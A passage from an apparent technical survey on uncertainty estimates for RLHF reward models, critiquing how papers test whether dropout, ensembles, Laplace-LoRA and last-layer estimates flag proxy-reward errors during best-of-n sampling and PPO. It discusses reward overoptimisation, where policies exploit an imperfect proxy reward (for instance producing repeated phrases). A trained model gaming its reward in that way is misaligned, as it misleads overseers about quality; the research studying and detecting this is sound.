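Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made an early comparison of dropout with ensembles, using simulated control tasks rather than language. They trained reward networks on comparisons between short recorded movements, then trained a policy on the learned reward. In one task, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and the preferences taught it to circle the maze anticlockwise. The system chose which pairs to send to the rater by how much several versions of the reward disagreed. These versions came either from an ensemble with different random starting weights or from one network with dropout on its last layer. They concluded that choosing by ensemble disagreement worked best.

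They tested whether the uncertainty helped choose questions, but did not test whether it was larger where the predicted reward was wrong. They also found that on many existing benchmarks, policies trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or better. Good performance on those benchmarks is therefore not evidence that the reward model or its uncertainty estimates are good, so they selected and built tasks where the reward mattered.

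For language, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, built a dropout reward model from Llama 2-Chat 7B. They added a linear layer between the embedding and the reward head to support dropout, and trained the model for one pass over 432,750 comparisons. For each pair, the masks give a distribution over the preference probability $P$. With $H$ for entropy, they define epistemic uncertainty as

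$$H(\mathbb E[P]) - \mathbb E[H(P)],$$

and aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathbb E[H(P)]$. A third measure, *balanced entropy*, combines the two.

On one of the training datasets, the epistemic part was low throughout and only weakly related to the score gap. Lee and colleagues attribute the low values to measuring uncertainty on the model's own training data. That is possible, but dropout near the output can also give low values because a score is the sum of many small contributions. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of a sigmoid of the score gap, so it almost inevitably followed the gap closely.

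They then used the estimates to train other models, sorting the pairs for DPO by epistemic uncertainty. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the most certain pairs first scored 5.84 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4. It scored 5.93 with the least certain pairs first and 5.73 in random order, so both sorted orders beat the random one. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.48 with the most certain pairs first, 6.21 with the least certain first, and 6.23 in random order. It's hard to conclude from these scores whether the uncertainty estimates were right.

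Giving less weight to pairs with high balanced entropy worked better. In head-to-head comparisons with the starting model on 80 questions, it scored about seven points higher on average than ordinary DPO, on a scale where 100 means a tie. But pairs with high balanced entropy tend to have small score gaps, so weighting by the gap alone might have achieved much of the improvement.

These downstream results don't show that uncertainty rises on the pairs the model gets wrong. There is some evidence against this, since the most uncertain dataset was not the one with the most errors. Balanced entropy and aleatoric uncertainty were higher on BeaverTails-Helpful than on the other preference datasets, yet the model ranked 74.0% of its held-out pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 67.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 50.1%, no better than chance, on Anthropic's harmlessness data with preferred responses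 rewritten by GPT-4. However, comparing whole datasets is crude, and epistemic uncertainty might have behaved differently.

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) use dropout in a policy trained with DPO. They wanted to use a limited number of labels on the most informative prompts, and preferred to measure the policy's uncertainty rather than that of a separate reward model. They added a dropout layer before the penultimate linear layer and fine-tuned the model with dropout on. For each prompt in a large batch, their algorithm makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the best response's chance of beating a typical response from the starting policy. It requests labels for the prompts where the two estimates differ most.

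The version for existing datasets builds the upper and lower bounds on a reward by adding up the standard deviations of the individual tokens. This is right only if the tokens' errors are perfectly correlated. For a response of 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the sum is 20, whereas independent errors would give 1. Long responses therefore tend to look very uncertain. The printed formula for a token's standard deviation also fails to subtract the mean, which would make every improbable token look uncertain, though this may be a misprint.

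Their theory covers a simpler setting, where the uncertainty comes from a kernel method. They prove that the worst-case gap between the learned policy and the best policy in this setting shrinks as labels accumulate. The proof requires the standard deviations to fall as the algorithm collects observations. A kernel posterior ensures this but dropout with a fixed rate doesn't, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the language models.

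In eight experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. Mehta and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than random selection late in training, but that the results were noisy and they could run only a few repetitions. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the models didn't learn to answer more questions correctly, but they did learn to abstain somewhat more often when their answer would have been wrong. In an appendix, Mehta and colleagues also use these questions, whose answers are known, to begin evaluating the dropout uncertainty itself.

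The main experiments measure how good the trained policy is, so the gain could come from the selection rule as much as from dropout. In a relevant comparison on existing datasets, selecting the prompts whose completions had the most variable log probabilities did worse than the full rule, which considers only whether the uncertainty could change the value of the best response.

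## How to measure whether uncertainty rises where the reward model is wrong

A direct test is to compute the uncertainty for responses or pairs outside the training data and check whether it is higher where a more reliable label contradicts the reward model. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same uncertainty estimate. The type of label needed also depends on the measure. A gold score or numerical rating gives the size of an error, but a single expert preference shows only whether the reward model ordered a pair correctly.

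### Putting proxy and gold scores on one scale

Let $r_i$ and $g_i$ be the proxy and gold scores of response $i$ to prompt $x$. Their plain difference is not an error, because each model has an arbitrary offset for every prompt and the scales may differ too. If the experimenter always marks the response with the higher gold score as preferred, for instance, the proxy can lower its loss by widening its gaps well beyond those of the gold model. A usable error is

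$$e_i = (r_i - \bar r_x) - s\,(g_i - \bar g_x),$$

where the averages run over ordinary responses to the same prompt and $s$ is the ratio of the two models' standard deviations across many prompts.

The averages should leave out heavily optimised responses. Suppose five ordinary responses have correct scores and a sixth, heavily optimised one scores 6 points too high. Averaging over all six would make the sixth look only 5 points too high and each of the others 1 point too low. Rescaling each prompt separately is also risky, because it magnifies trivial differences when the responses are about equally good.

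The uncertainty should be centred in the same way, so that it describes $r_i - \bar r_x$ and not $r_i$ alone. Otherwise it may mostly reflect the offset. However, offsets do not always explain all the variation between reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial variance across ten reward models even in a check that ruled out constant offsets as the only difference.

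Measuring error on comparisons avoids the offset problem. The proxy and the gold model each give a preference probability for every pair, and the error is the KL divergence between the two. Gleave and Irving (2022) used this design to test ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one reward model on their full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated it as an oracle. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities, so they knew the true probability for every pair.

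### Rank correlation

Gleave and Irving measured the Spearman correlation between the error and the ensemble's variance. This correlation replaces both quantities with their ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$ and there are no ties among the $n$ cases,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the uncertainties and the errors have the same order, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. Doubling every uncertainty leaves the value unchanged, so a badly chosen overall scale does not affect it. The measure needs graded errors, and therefore gold scores, numerical ratings or many raters per pair.

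The highest correlation Gleave and Irving found was 0.36, which they considered weak. But even a perfect posterior would give a correlation well below 1, because a response with a wide margin of error can have an accurate score by luck. Suppose each error is a Gaussian draw with exactly the stated standard deviation, and the standard deviations follow a lognormal distribution with about two thirds between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. The Spearman correlation between the standard deviation and the absolute error is then only about 0.45. Experimenters can find the correlation a perfect posterior would give on their own data by drawing one set of weights from the posterior, treating its scores as the truth, and correlating the stated standard deviations with the resulting absolute errors.

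### Detecting wrongly ordered pairs

With only one reliable preference per pair, the natural measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Let $n_1$ be the number of pairs that the reward model orders wrongly and $n_0$ the number that it orders correctly. Following *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025),

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{correct}} \Big(\mathbf 1[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_i = u_j]\Big).$$

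The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random pair the reward model ranks wrongly has a larger uncertainty than a random pair it ranks correctly, with ties counting half. An uninformative uncertainty estimate scores 0.5.

Label noise distorts the result. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the apparent errors are real errors and a fraction $b$ of the apparently correct pairs are really correct. If the labelling mistakes are random, the expansion in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reduces to

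$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (a+b-1)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose a reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly and its uncertainty has a true AUROC of 0.80 for detecting its errors. If raters mislabel a quarter of the pairs at random, 57% of the model's apparent errors are the raters' mistakes, and the measured AUROC is 0.61. Mistakes that aren't random can raise the measured AUROC. For example, if an automatic checker errs more often on long responses and the uncertainty also grows with length, the uncertainty will appear to predict model errors that are actually the checker's mistakes.

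Comparing AUROCs across reward models is also difficult because each model makes different errors. Critics have constructed an artificial classifier whose AUROC rises as its accuracy falls. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports that this does not happen in practice, based on a rank correlation of 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 523 image classifiers. The problem does not arise when several uncertainty estimates share one set of scores, as when a developer fits different posteriors around the same trained weights. Dropout training changes the scores as well as the uncertainty estimates, so a fair comparison has to report accuracy alongside AUROC.

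### Setting aside the most uncertain cases

A user who plans to send uncertain cases to a person will want to know the model's error rate on the rest. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines *coverage* as the fraction of cases the model still decides and *selective risk* as its average loss on them. The area under the curve of risk against coverage summarises performance across all cut-offs. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) also reports a single point on the curve, the error rate after discarding the most uncertain 20% of cases.

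For example, suppose a reward model orders 200 of 1,000 pairs wrongly, and 100 of those errors are among the 200 pairs it is most uncertain about. Discarding the 200 most uncertain pairs lowers the error rate from 20% to 12.5%. Discarding 200 pairs at random would leave it at 20%, and if the 200 most uncertain pairs were exactly the 200 errors, discarding them would lower it to zero. This test needs only yes-or-no labels, but its result depends on the model's accuracy as well as its uncertainty.

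Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the idea to numerical ratings and measure the prediction error on the least uncertain half of the test set. Their results depend heavily on the choice of error measure. On HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, Monte Carlo dropout had a mean squared error of 0.437 on its least uncertain half, against 0.611 for an ordinary model on random halves. But $R^2$, the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.357 to 0.369. Together these figures imply that the variance of the ratings was about 27% lower in the half selected using dropout. That half seems to contain responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict in absolute terms.

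### Interval coverage and calibration

*Coverage* also means how often a confidence interval contains the true value. If errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $u$, the interval $r \pm 2u$ should contain the true reward about 95% of the time. Checking this requires true rewards in the same units as the proxy's, either ratings on the scale the model learned or carefully normalised gold scores.

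Pan and colleagues distinguish *marginal* coverage, which holds on average over all responses, from *conditional* coverage, which holds for each kind of response. Intervals with 95% marginal coverage can fail for every overoptimised response if those make up 5% of the test set. They prove that their method approaches conditional coverage as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that test responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Optimising the policy violates that assumption, and they acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

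For a preference probability, a single pick can't show whether an interval is right, because the pick is 0 or 1 while the truth may be 0.7. The usual solution is to group pairs with similar predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^M \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathbb P(B_m) - p(B_m)\,\big|,$$

where $\mathbb P(B_m)$ is the observed frequency in a bin and $p(B_m)$ the average prediction. This works with ordinary noisy labels, provided there are many of them.

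A reward model can be well calibrated without being less confident on the pairs it gets wrong. A model that is right on 65% of pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 65% has an expected calibration error of zero, although its confidence never varies. Gleave and Irving found that preference probabilities were well calibrated even though epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

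*RewardUQ* extends calibration to the bounds of an interval. For each bin, it measures how far the average lower bound exceeds the observed frequency, counting zero if it doesn't, and adds up the results. An interval from 0 to 1 therefore always gets a perfect score, so this measure means little without the interval widths.

### Six responses and one bad choice

These measures all treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, but best-of-$n$ sampling is more likely to select a response whose score is overestimated. The table shows proxy and gold scores for six responses to one prompt, already centred and on a common scale. The error is the proxy score minus the gold score.

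| Response | Proxy score | Gold score | Error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.6 | +2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.3 | −2.9 | +2.6 | 2.0 |
| E | −1.3 | 0.9 | −2.2 | 1.6 |
| F | −1.6 | 1.6 | −3.2 | 2.5 |

The uncertainty looks good. It gives the same ranking as the absolute errors, except that A is two ranks too low and B and C are each one rank too high. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 36/210 = 0.83$. Intervals of two standard deviations contain five of the six gold scores.

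Best-of-six picks A, the only response whose interval does not contain its gold score. A has the second-lowest gold score, and its error is five times its stated standard deviation. A also has the highest proxy score and the lowest uncertainty, so no penalty on uncertainty, however large, would change the choice. The large uncertainties belong to D, E and F, which already have lower proxy scores than A.

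The rank correlation is −0.37 when the signed error replaces the absolute error. Variance does not show the direction of an error, so it should not be expected to distinguish D from F. But selection favours overrated responses, increasingly so as the search gets harder. A test for overoptimisation should therefore take the top-scoring response for each of many prompts, measure how much the proxy overrates it, and check whether the uncertainty rises with that amount. Repeating this for larger $n$ would show whether the uncertainty still rises with overrating under stronger selection.

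### What an estimate has to beat

The *reward margin*, the absolute gap between two scores, needs no extra computation, and small margins predict disagreement with human labels even when the reward model is perfect. If a perfect model has a gap of 0.5 on half of the pairs and 3 on the other half, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model will contradict it on 38% of the first group and 5% of the second. Treating a small margin as high uncertainty then gives an AUROC of 0.75 against their labels. The correct epistemic uncertainty is zero for every pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A test on single human labels can therefore rank a measure of rater disagreement above a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

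The margin can also affect tests against a gold model. Gleave and Irving measured the variance of the preference probability rather than the score gap. If the gap has standard deviation $t$ across ensemble members and differs from the gold model's gap by $\delta$, the standard deviation of the probability is roughly $p(1-p)\,t$ and the KL error is roughly $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\,\delta^2$. Both shrink as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so some of the correlation between them may come from the margin.

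Response length is another simple baseline. Under several of the estimators above, longer responses can get larger uncertainties for reasons unrelated to missing comparisons, and optimised policies often write longer responses. Distance from the training data is a third baseline, measured for example from an embedding to its nearest neighbours in the training set. It requires no posterior, and if it finds errors as well as a curvature-based uncertainty does, the curvature calculation adds nothing.

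One way to control for margin, length and distance is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the reward model's errors from them, then check whether adding the uncertainty improves predictions on held-out pairs. The uncertainty should outperform the margin most easily on overoptimised responses, which usually win by a large margin. Published comparisons often use weaker baselines. Pan and colleagues include a random half of the test set as a baseline, and Xu and colleagues, who send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, compare this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

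### Unfamiliar data and individual errors

A common check is whether average uncertainty is higher on data unlike the training set. An estimate can pass this check even if, within each dataset, it is no higher for the reward model's errors than for its correct predictions. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 for every familiar pair and 2 for every unfamiliar one, with equal numbers of each and error rates of 20% and 40%. The AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.62 when the sets are pooled, because the unfamiliar set has both higher uncertainty and more errors. The measures above should therefore be computed separately for each dataset.

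Average uncertainty can be higher on a dataset where the reward model is more accurate. Xu and colleagues found higher average uncertainty on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on data like their training set. Accuracy was lower on RM-Bench than on the validation pairs (68.0% against 79.3%), but it was higher on RewardBench, at 87.3%. Noisier validation labels may partly explain why accuracy was lower on the validation pairs than on RewardBench.

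Accuracy also fell as uncertainty rose within the benchmarks, with p-values below $10^{-29}$ on RewardBench and $10^{-136}$ on RM-Bench. These p-values are so small mostly because there are thousands of pairs. If the tests used individual pairs, a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2 would be enough to produce either.

### RewardUQ's ranking score

*RewardUQ* combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number. It gives each response an interval $r \pm \beta u$ and counts a prediction as *confident* if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The *confident-true rate* is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the *confident-false rate* is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of those that are confident. The ranking score is

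$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the proportion of correct predictions that are confident minus the proportion of wrong predictions that are confident. *RewardUQ* gives an example of two models that get the same score but fail to flag different shares of their errors. The first is confident on 40 of 100 correct predictions and 2 of 10 wrong ones, so it scores $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and fails to flag a fifth of its errors. The second is confident on 70 of 100 correct predictions and 5 of 10 wrong ones, so it scores $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ but fails to flag half of its errors.

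The published results use $\alpha = 0.2$, which breaks the tie, with the second model scoring 0.52 and the first 0.33. But a model with the same 110 predictions and no uncertainty would be confident every time and score 0.65, more than either. Marking pairs as confident at random raises this score on average whenever accuracy is above 50%. *RewardUQ* also filters models by calibration when it chooses hyperparameters, but this may not exclude a model with no uncertainty. With zero-width intervals the bound error is half the ECE, so any such model with an ECE below 0.02 would meet the limit of 0.01.

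Like the preference bounds, the overlap rule ignores the covariance between two scores. It counts a comparison as confident only if the gap between the scores exceeds $\beta(u + u')$. *RewardUQ* sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for Bayesian linear heads, so the responses $(1,3)$ and $(0,3)$ from the earlier two-feature example would need a gap of 3. Their gap of 0.90 counts as unconfident, although it is four times its own standard deviation. For dropout and for ensembles of small heads, $\beta$ is 2, so comparisons between methods also depend on its value.

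If $u$ is the same for every response, the rule becomes a threshold on the margin. For the perfect reward model with gaps of 0.5 and 3, a threshold between the two gives $\mathrm{RS}_0 = 0.49$. A high ranking score therefore does not show that the uncertainty varies between responses.

### Why a successful penalty is indirect evidence

Many papers skip these tests and report only that subtracting an uncertainty penalty raised the gold score. The penalty may have done so by weakening the optimisation, as a larger KL coefficient would, or by discouraging long responses. With ensembles or dropout, averaging several scores may have made the reward estimate itself more accurate. Experimenters also usually try several penalty weights, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned weight may compensate for miscalibration in the variance. Their derivation fixes the weight on a Gaussian variance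 at $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. An improvement at that preset weight would be more convincing because the experimenter would not have tuned the weight to produce it.

A better control would be to shuffle the uncertainties at random among each prompt's responses, then rerun the same selection with the same penalty weight. This keeps the sizes of the penalties but no longer matches them to the right responses. If the gold score improves as much as it did with the real penalties, the uncertainty estimates did not help identify which responses the reward model had misjudged. Penalising length or distance from the training data instead would test whether either one explains the improvement.

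Failure on a downstream task is equally hard to interpret. Gleave and Irving first used their ensembles to choose which comparisons to label and did no better than random choice. The ensemble variance might have been a poor estimate of uncertainty, the selection rule might have made poor use of a good estimate, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. They built the oracle experiment to separate these possibilities.

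## Tests against a gold reward model

Researchers have used gold reward models to test two of the single-model uncertainty estimates, a Laplace approximation over adapters and an estimate from the last layer. Only the last-layer experiment compared the uncertainty itself with the proxy reward model's error.

### How the design works

These tests follow the design of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold model both labels the proxy's training pairs and scores the responses that the proxy selects. Some later researchers also flip training labels at random, which adds to the proxy's errors without making the gold model's scores less reliable.

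Best-of-$n$ sampling would be expensive to test directly, because every repetition at $n = 10{,}000$ would need 10,000 new responses. Yang and colleagues use an estimator from earlier work that avoids this. They draw $N$ responses once for each prompt and average over every possible subset of size $n$. Sort the responses by proxy score from lowest to highest, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the $i$-th. That response wins a subset when the other $n-1$ members all rank below it, so the expected gold score for the prompt is

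$$R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_{(i)}.$$

The six responses A to F in the earlier example form 20 possible sets of three. A wins ten of these sets, B six, C three and D one, so the winner's expected gold score is −0.2. The expected gold score is 0 for a single random response, and the winner among all six has a gold score of −0.6.

An uncertainty penalty changes only how the responses are ranked. Every method chooses from the same responses with the same gold scores, so no method can look better because it happened to sample better ones.

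### Laplace-LoRA in best-of-n sampling

As in their overtrained example, Yang and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. They fine-tuned the policy and the proxy, both Pythia models, on 10,000 demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with example responses and human preferences. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, and the gold model, AlpacaFarm's own reward model, labelled the preferred one to create the proxy's training pairs.

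Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 validation prompts, which allows a KL divergence of up to about 8.4. Without a penalty, the proxy score of the selected response kept rising with $n$, but its gold score began to fall at large $n$. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty gave what they call considerable benefits. They tried penalty weights $k$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10. Penalties on the standard deviation and on the variance performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at lower KL divergences. They show the gains only as curves of normalised scores, so it is hard to say how much better the selected responses would seem to a reader.

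In further runs with $k$ up to 30, performance fell more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty, which Yang and colleagues describe as more robust. This may be partly because the same $k$ can make the standard-deviation penalty much stronger. If a typical standard deviation is 0.1, then at $k = 30$ the standard-deviation penalty is 3 and the variance penalty is 0.3.

Like any gain from a penalty, these results are only indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates, because an uninformative penalty could also produce a gain. If the proxy scores for a prompt are Gaussian, the best of 12,500 responses scores about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If a random penalty with the same spread is subtracted from each score before selection, the selected response's original proxy score is only about 2.8 standard deviations above average, roughly what plain best-of-200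 achieves. If the gold score has already peaked by $n = 12{,}500$, random penalties could therefore raise it, for much the same reason that drawing fewer responses could.

The penalised curve should therefore be compared with the unpenalised curve's peak. If a penalty only slows the decline after that peak, a developer could get the same benefit by drawing fewer responses, which also takes less compute. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this distinction or include a control with shuffled penalties.

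They mention that the penalty affects the proxy curves more at higher KL divergences, and consider this a promising sign that the uncertainty behaves as expected. If those curves show the proxy's unpenalised score for each selected response, random penalties would produce the same pattern. In the Gaussian example, random penalties lower the selected response's score by 0.45 standard deviations at $n = 10$ and by 1.1 at $n = 12{,}500$. If the curves show the penalised score instead, the pattern would mean that high-scoring responses tend to have larger variances. That would be more interesting, but it would still relate the variance to the proxy score and not to the error.

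Yang and colleagues also trained several proxies, each with different initial adapter weights and a different order of the training data. Averaging the scores of these proxies clearly beat the single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average improved the gold score further. This suggests that the penalty provides a benefit that averaging alone does not. But their standard ensemble uses only the mean score, with no penalty for disagreement between its members, so the experiment can't show whether the Laplace variance is a better warning than that disagreement.

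### A claim about reinforcement learning without results

The same paper claims in its conclusion that the benefit also holds in RLHF, and that the method achieves the highest gold reward there without a KL penalty. No experiment in the paper supports this. The only reinforcement learning it shows is the run against the plain proxy that produced "ensure quality and quality". The section on policy optimisation describes only best-of-$n$ sampling, and an appendix that is supposed to detail the reinforcement learning covers only supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training.

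Yang and colleagues claim success only in best-of-$n$ sampling in their abstracts for two 2024 workshops, the first at the machine-learning conference ICLR and the second at ICML. The broader claim in the conclusion may be left over from another draft. The results behind it have not been published, so the only published tests of Laplace-LoRA on reward models use best-of-$n$ sampling.

This matters because best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning produce different responses. Best-of-$n$ can make any kind of response at most $n$ times as common as under the starting policy. If the policy writes pages of repeated phrases once in a billion responses, even best-of-12,500 will produce them less than once in 80,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so after enough steps repeated phrases can become the policy's usual answer. Yang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have rarely, if ever,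 produced the kind of failure they use to motivate their method.

### The last-layer estimate during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their estimate $U$, which measures how unusual a response's embedding is relative to the training embeddings, while a policy was overoptimising. They used two datasets of human preferences: Anthropic HH, which contains about 170,000 dialogues with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries.

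They split each dataset in half. On the first half, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold model on the human labels, starting from Vicuna for the dialogues and from LLaMA for the summaries. They then relabelled the same pairs by sampling from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, added random mislabelling in 30% of the pairs, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA proxy on the result. The proxy's validation accuracy was 69% on the dialogues and 76% on the summaries. If the mislabelling had also flipped 30% of the validation labels, even a perfect model's expected accuracy would be at most 70%. So either they left the validation labels clean, or "random mislabelling" means replacing a label with one chosen at random, which leaves half of those labels unchanged.

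Zhang and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 1,500 steps on prompts from the second half of each dataset. They set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimisation. Every ten steps they saved the policy's responses and computed the proxy score, the gold score and several uncertainty estimates for them.

$U$ rose on both datasets as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. It also generally increased with the number of training steps after the two scores began to diverge. This is the most direct evidence from a gold model for any single-model estimate, because it relates the uncertainty to the error without using a penalty.

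This evidence is still coarse, because both $U$ and the reward model's error grow as training moves the policy away from where it started. They would be correlated over a whole run even if $U$ were identical for every response at a given step. A developer could use such an estimate to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which responses at a given step to distrust. The KL divergence from the starting policy also grows during such a run and takes almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether $U$ was higher for the responses that the reward model scored less accurately within one step, or whether it predicted the error better than the KL divergence did. They could check both with the responses they saved.

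The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, since they describe no step that puts the two models' scores on one scale. Label noise alone would give the models different scales. If 30% of the labels are flipped, a pair that the gold model separates by 2 points has an observed preference of about 65% instead of 88%, and an ideal proxy would learn a gap of only 0.6. This compression should make it harder for the proxy score to exceed the gold score, so it doesn't explain the divergence, but it does distort the errors that $U$ is supposed to match.

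### Ensembles and Gaussian processes on the same runs

The experiment also tested an ensemble of three reward models with 7 billion parameters each. Its uncertainty correlated with error about as well as $U$ did, but scoring took about three times as much computation. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to roughly match the total size of the single proxy, did much worse. On the summaries, the disagreement between these models did not rise steadily with the gap, and the correlation was negative. Using five of these smaller models did not improve the results.

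Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 3-billion-parameter models were too small to learn the preferences well. The setup may also have put them at a disadvantage, because PPO searched for responses that the 7-billion-parameter proxy overrated, and the gap appears to be that proxy's error. The small models' disagreement reflects their own uncertainty. They might well all give a response a low score when the large proxy overrates it, and their low disagreement would then be correct but useless as a warning about the large proxy. The comparison supports estimating uncertainty from the model under test, but it doesn't show that $U$ is better than an ensemble at estimating a model's own errors.

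Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the last-layer embeddings, using 2,000 random training examples. With a linear kernel, its variance is proportional to $U^2$ computed from the same examples if the noise variance equals $\lambda$. With the more common Gaussian kernel, the variance depends on the distance to those examples. On the dialogues, the Gaussian process's uncertainty behaved much like $U$. On the summaries, it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores were still close and $U$ stayed low.

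They treat this as a fault of the Gaussian process and a reason to prefer $U$. I am less sure of that reading if the aim is epistemic uncertainty, because the policy may have moved to unfamiliar summaries that the proxy happened to score correctly, in which case a wide margin was appropriate.

 Choosing $U$ because it followed the gap more closely on these runs also makes the same runs weaker evidence for it.

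### From the uncertainty estimate to a better policy

Zhang and colleagues then used $U$ in training, in two ways. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from each response's score. The other, which they call AdvPO, looks for the most pessimistic reward head that is still plausible and trains the policy against it. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. With $M$ as before and $\hat\theta$ for the trained head weights, the pessimistic value of the policy is

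$$\min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M \le b} g^\top\theta \;=\; g^\top\hat\theta - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately, since the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. If two responses differ from the reference by equal and opposite amounts, the differences cancel in $g$ and AdvPO applies no penalty, whereas separate penalties would lower both scores. AdvPO may train better policies for this reason, in which case its success is little evidence that $U$ identifies individual responses that the proxy misjudges.

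In the gold-model experiment, the gold score fell under plain PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to its starting point. The uncertainty $U$ also remained stable under AdvPO, but this does not independently confirm the result, because the objective penalises uncertainty and Zhang and colleagues chose $b$ partly by checking that it levelled $U$ off. Subtracting a penalty makes rewards smaller, which acts like a lower learning rate, so they scaled the penalised rewards back up to control for this possible confound.

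They also trained policies with reward models fitted to the original human labels, and compared the resulting responses in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If its two judgments were inconsistent or it declared a tie, three people voted. The comparisons used 200 prompts for dialogue and 100 for summarization. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

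| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Separate penalties against a penalty from three 3B models | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

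The top row best isolates the effect of using $U$. On the dialogues, separate penalties won 67 comparisons and lost 54, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. On the summaries they won 50 and lost 30, a gap that chance would match or exceed only about 3% of the time. The second row mixes two effects, because the penalties came with different reward models. A model with 7 billion parameters may give better scores than three smaller ones, regardless of how useful its uncertainty estimates are.

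AdvPO beats PPO 75 to 18 on the summaries, but only 55 to 39 when PPO also uses reference responses. For plain PPO, subtracting a reference score doesn't change which policy is best, since that score doesn't depend on the policy, but it can make learning steadier. Much of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from the reference responses rather than the uncertainty. The remaining difference could arise by chance about 12% of the time on the summaries and 7% on the dialogues.

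The choice of checkpoints also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which is risky when high rewards can't be trusted. For AdvPO, they kept one with a high reward where uncertainty was not still rising. Some of the gain could come from stopping at a better time. If so, using $U$ to decide when to stop PPO would be practical and simpler than AdvPO, but they did not test PPO with the same stopping rule.

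The human votes make the comparison fairer, but it is still an indirect test. People saw only the pairs on which GPT-4's judgments were inconclusive or inconsistent, so they did not check any consistent preference in those judgments, such as one for longer answers. The votes also compare whole policies, so they do not show whether the reward model was more uncertain about the responses it had overrated.

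### Dropout and larger proxies

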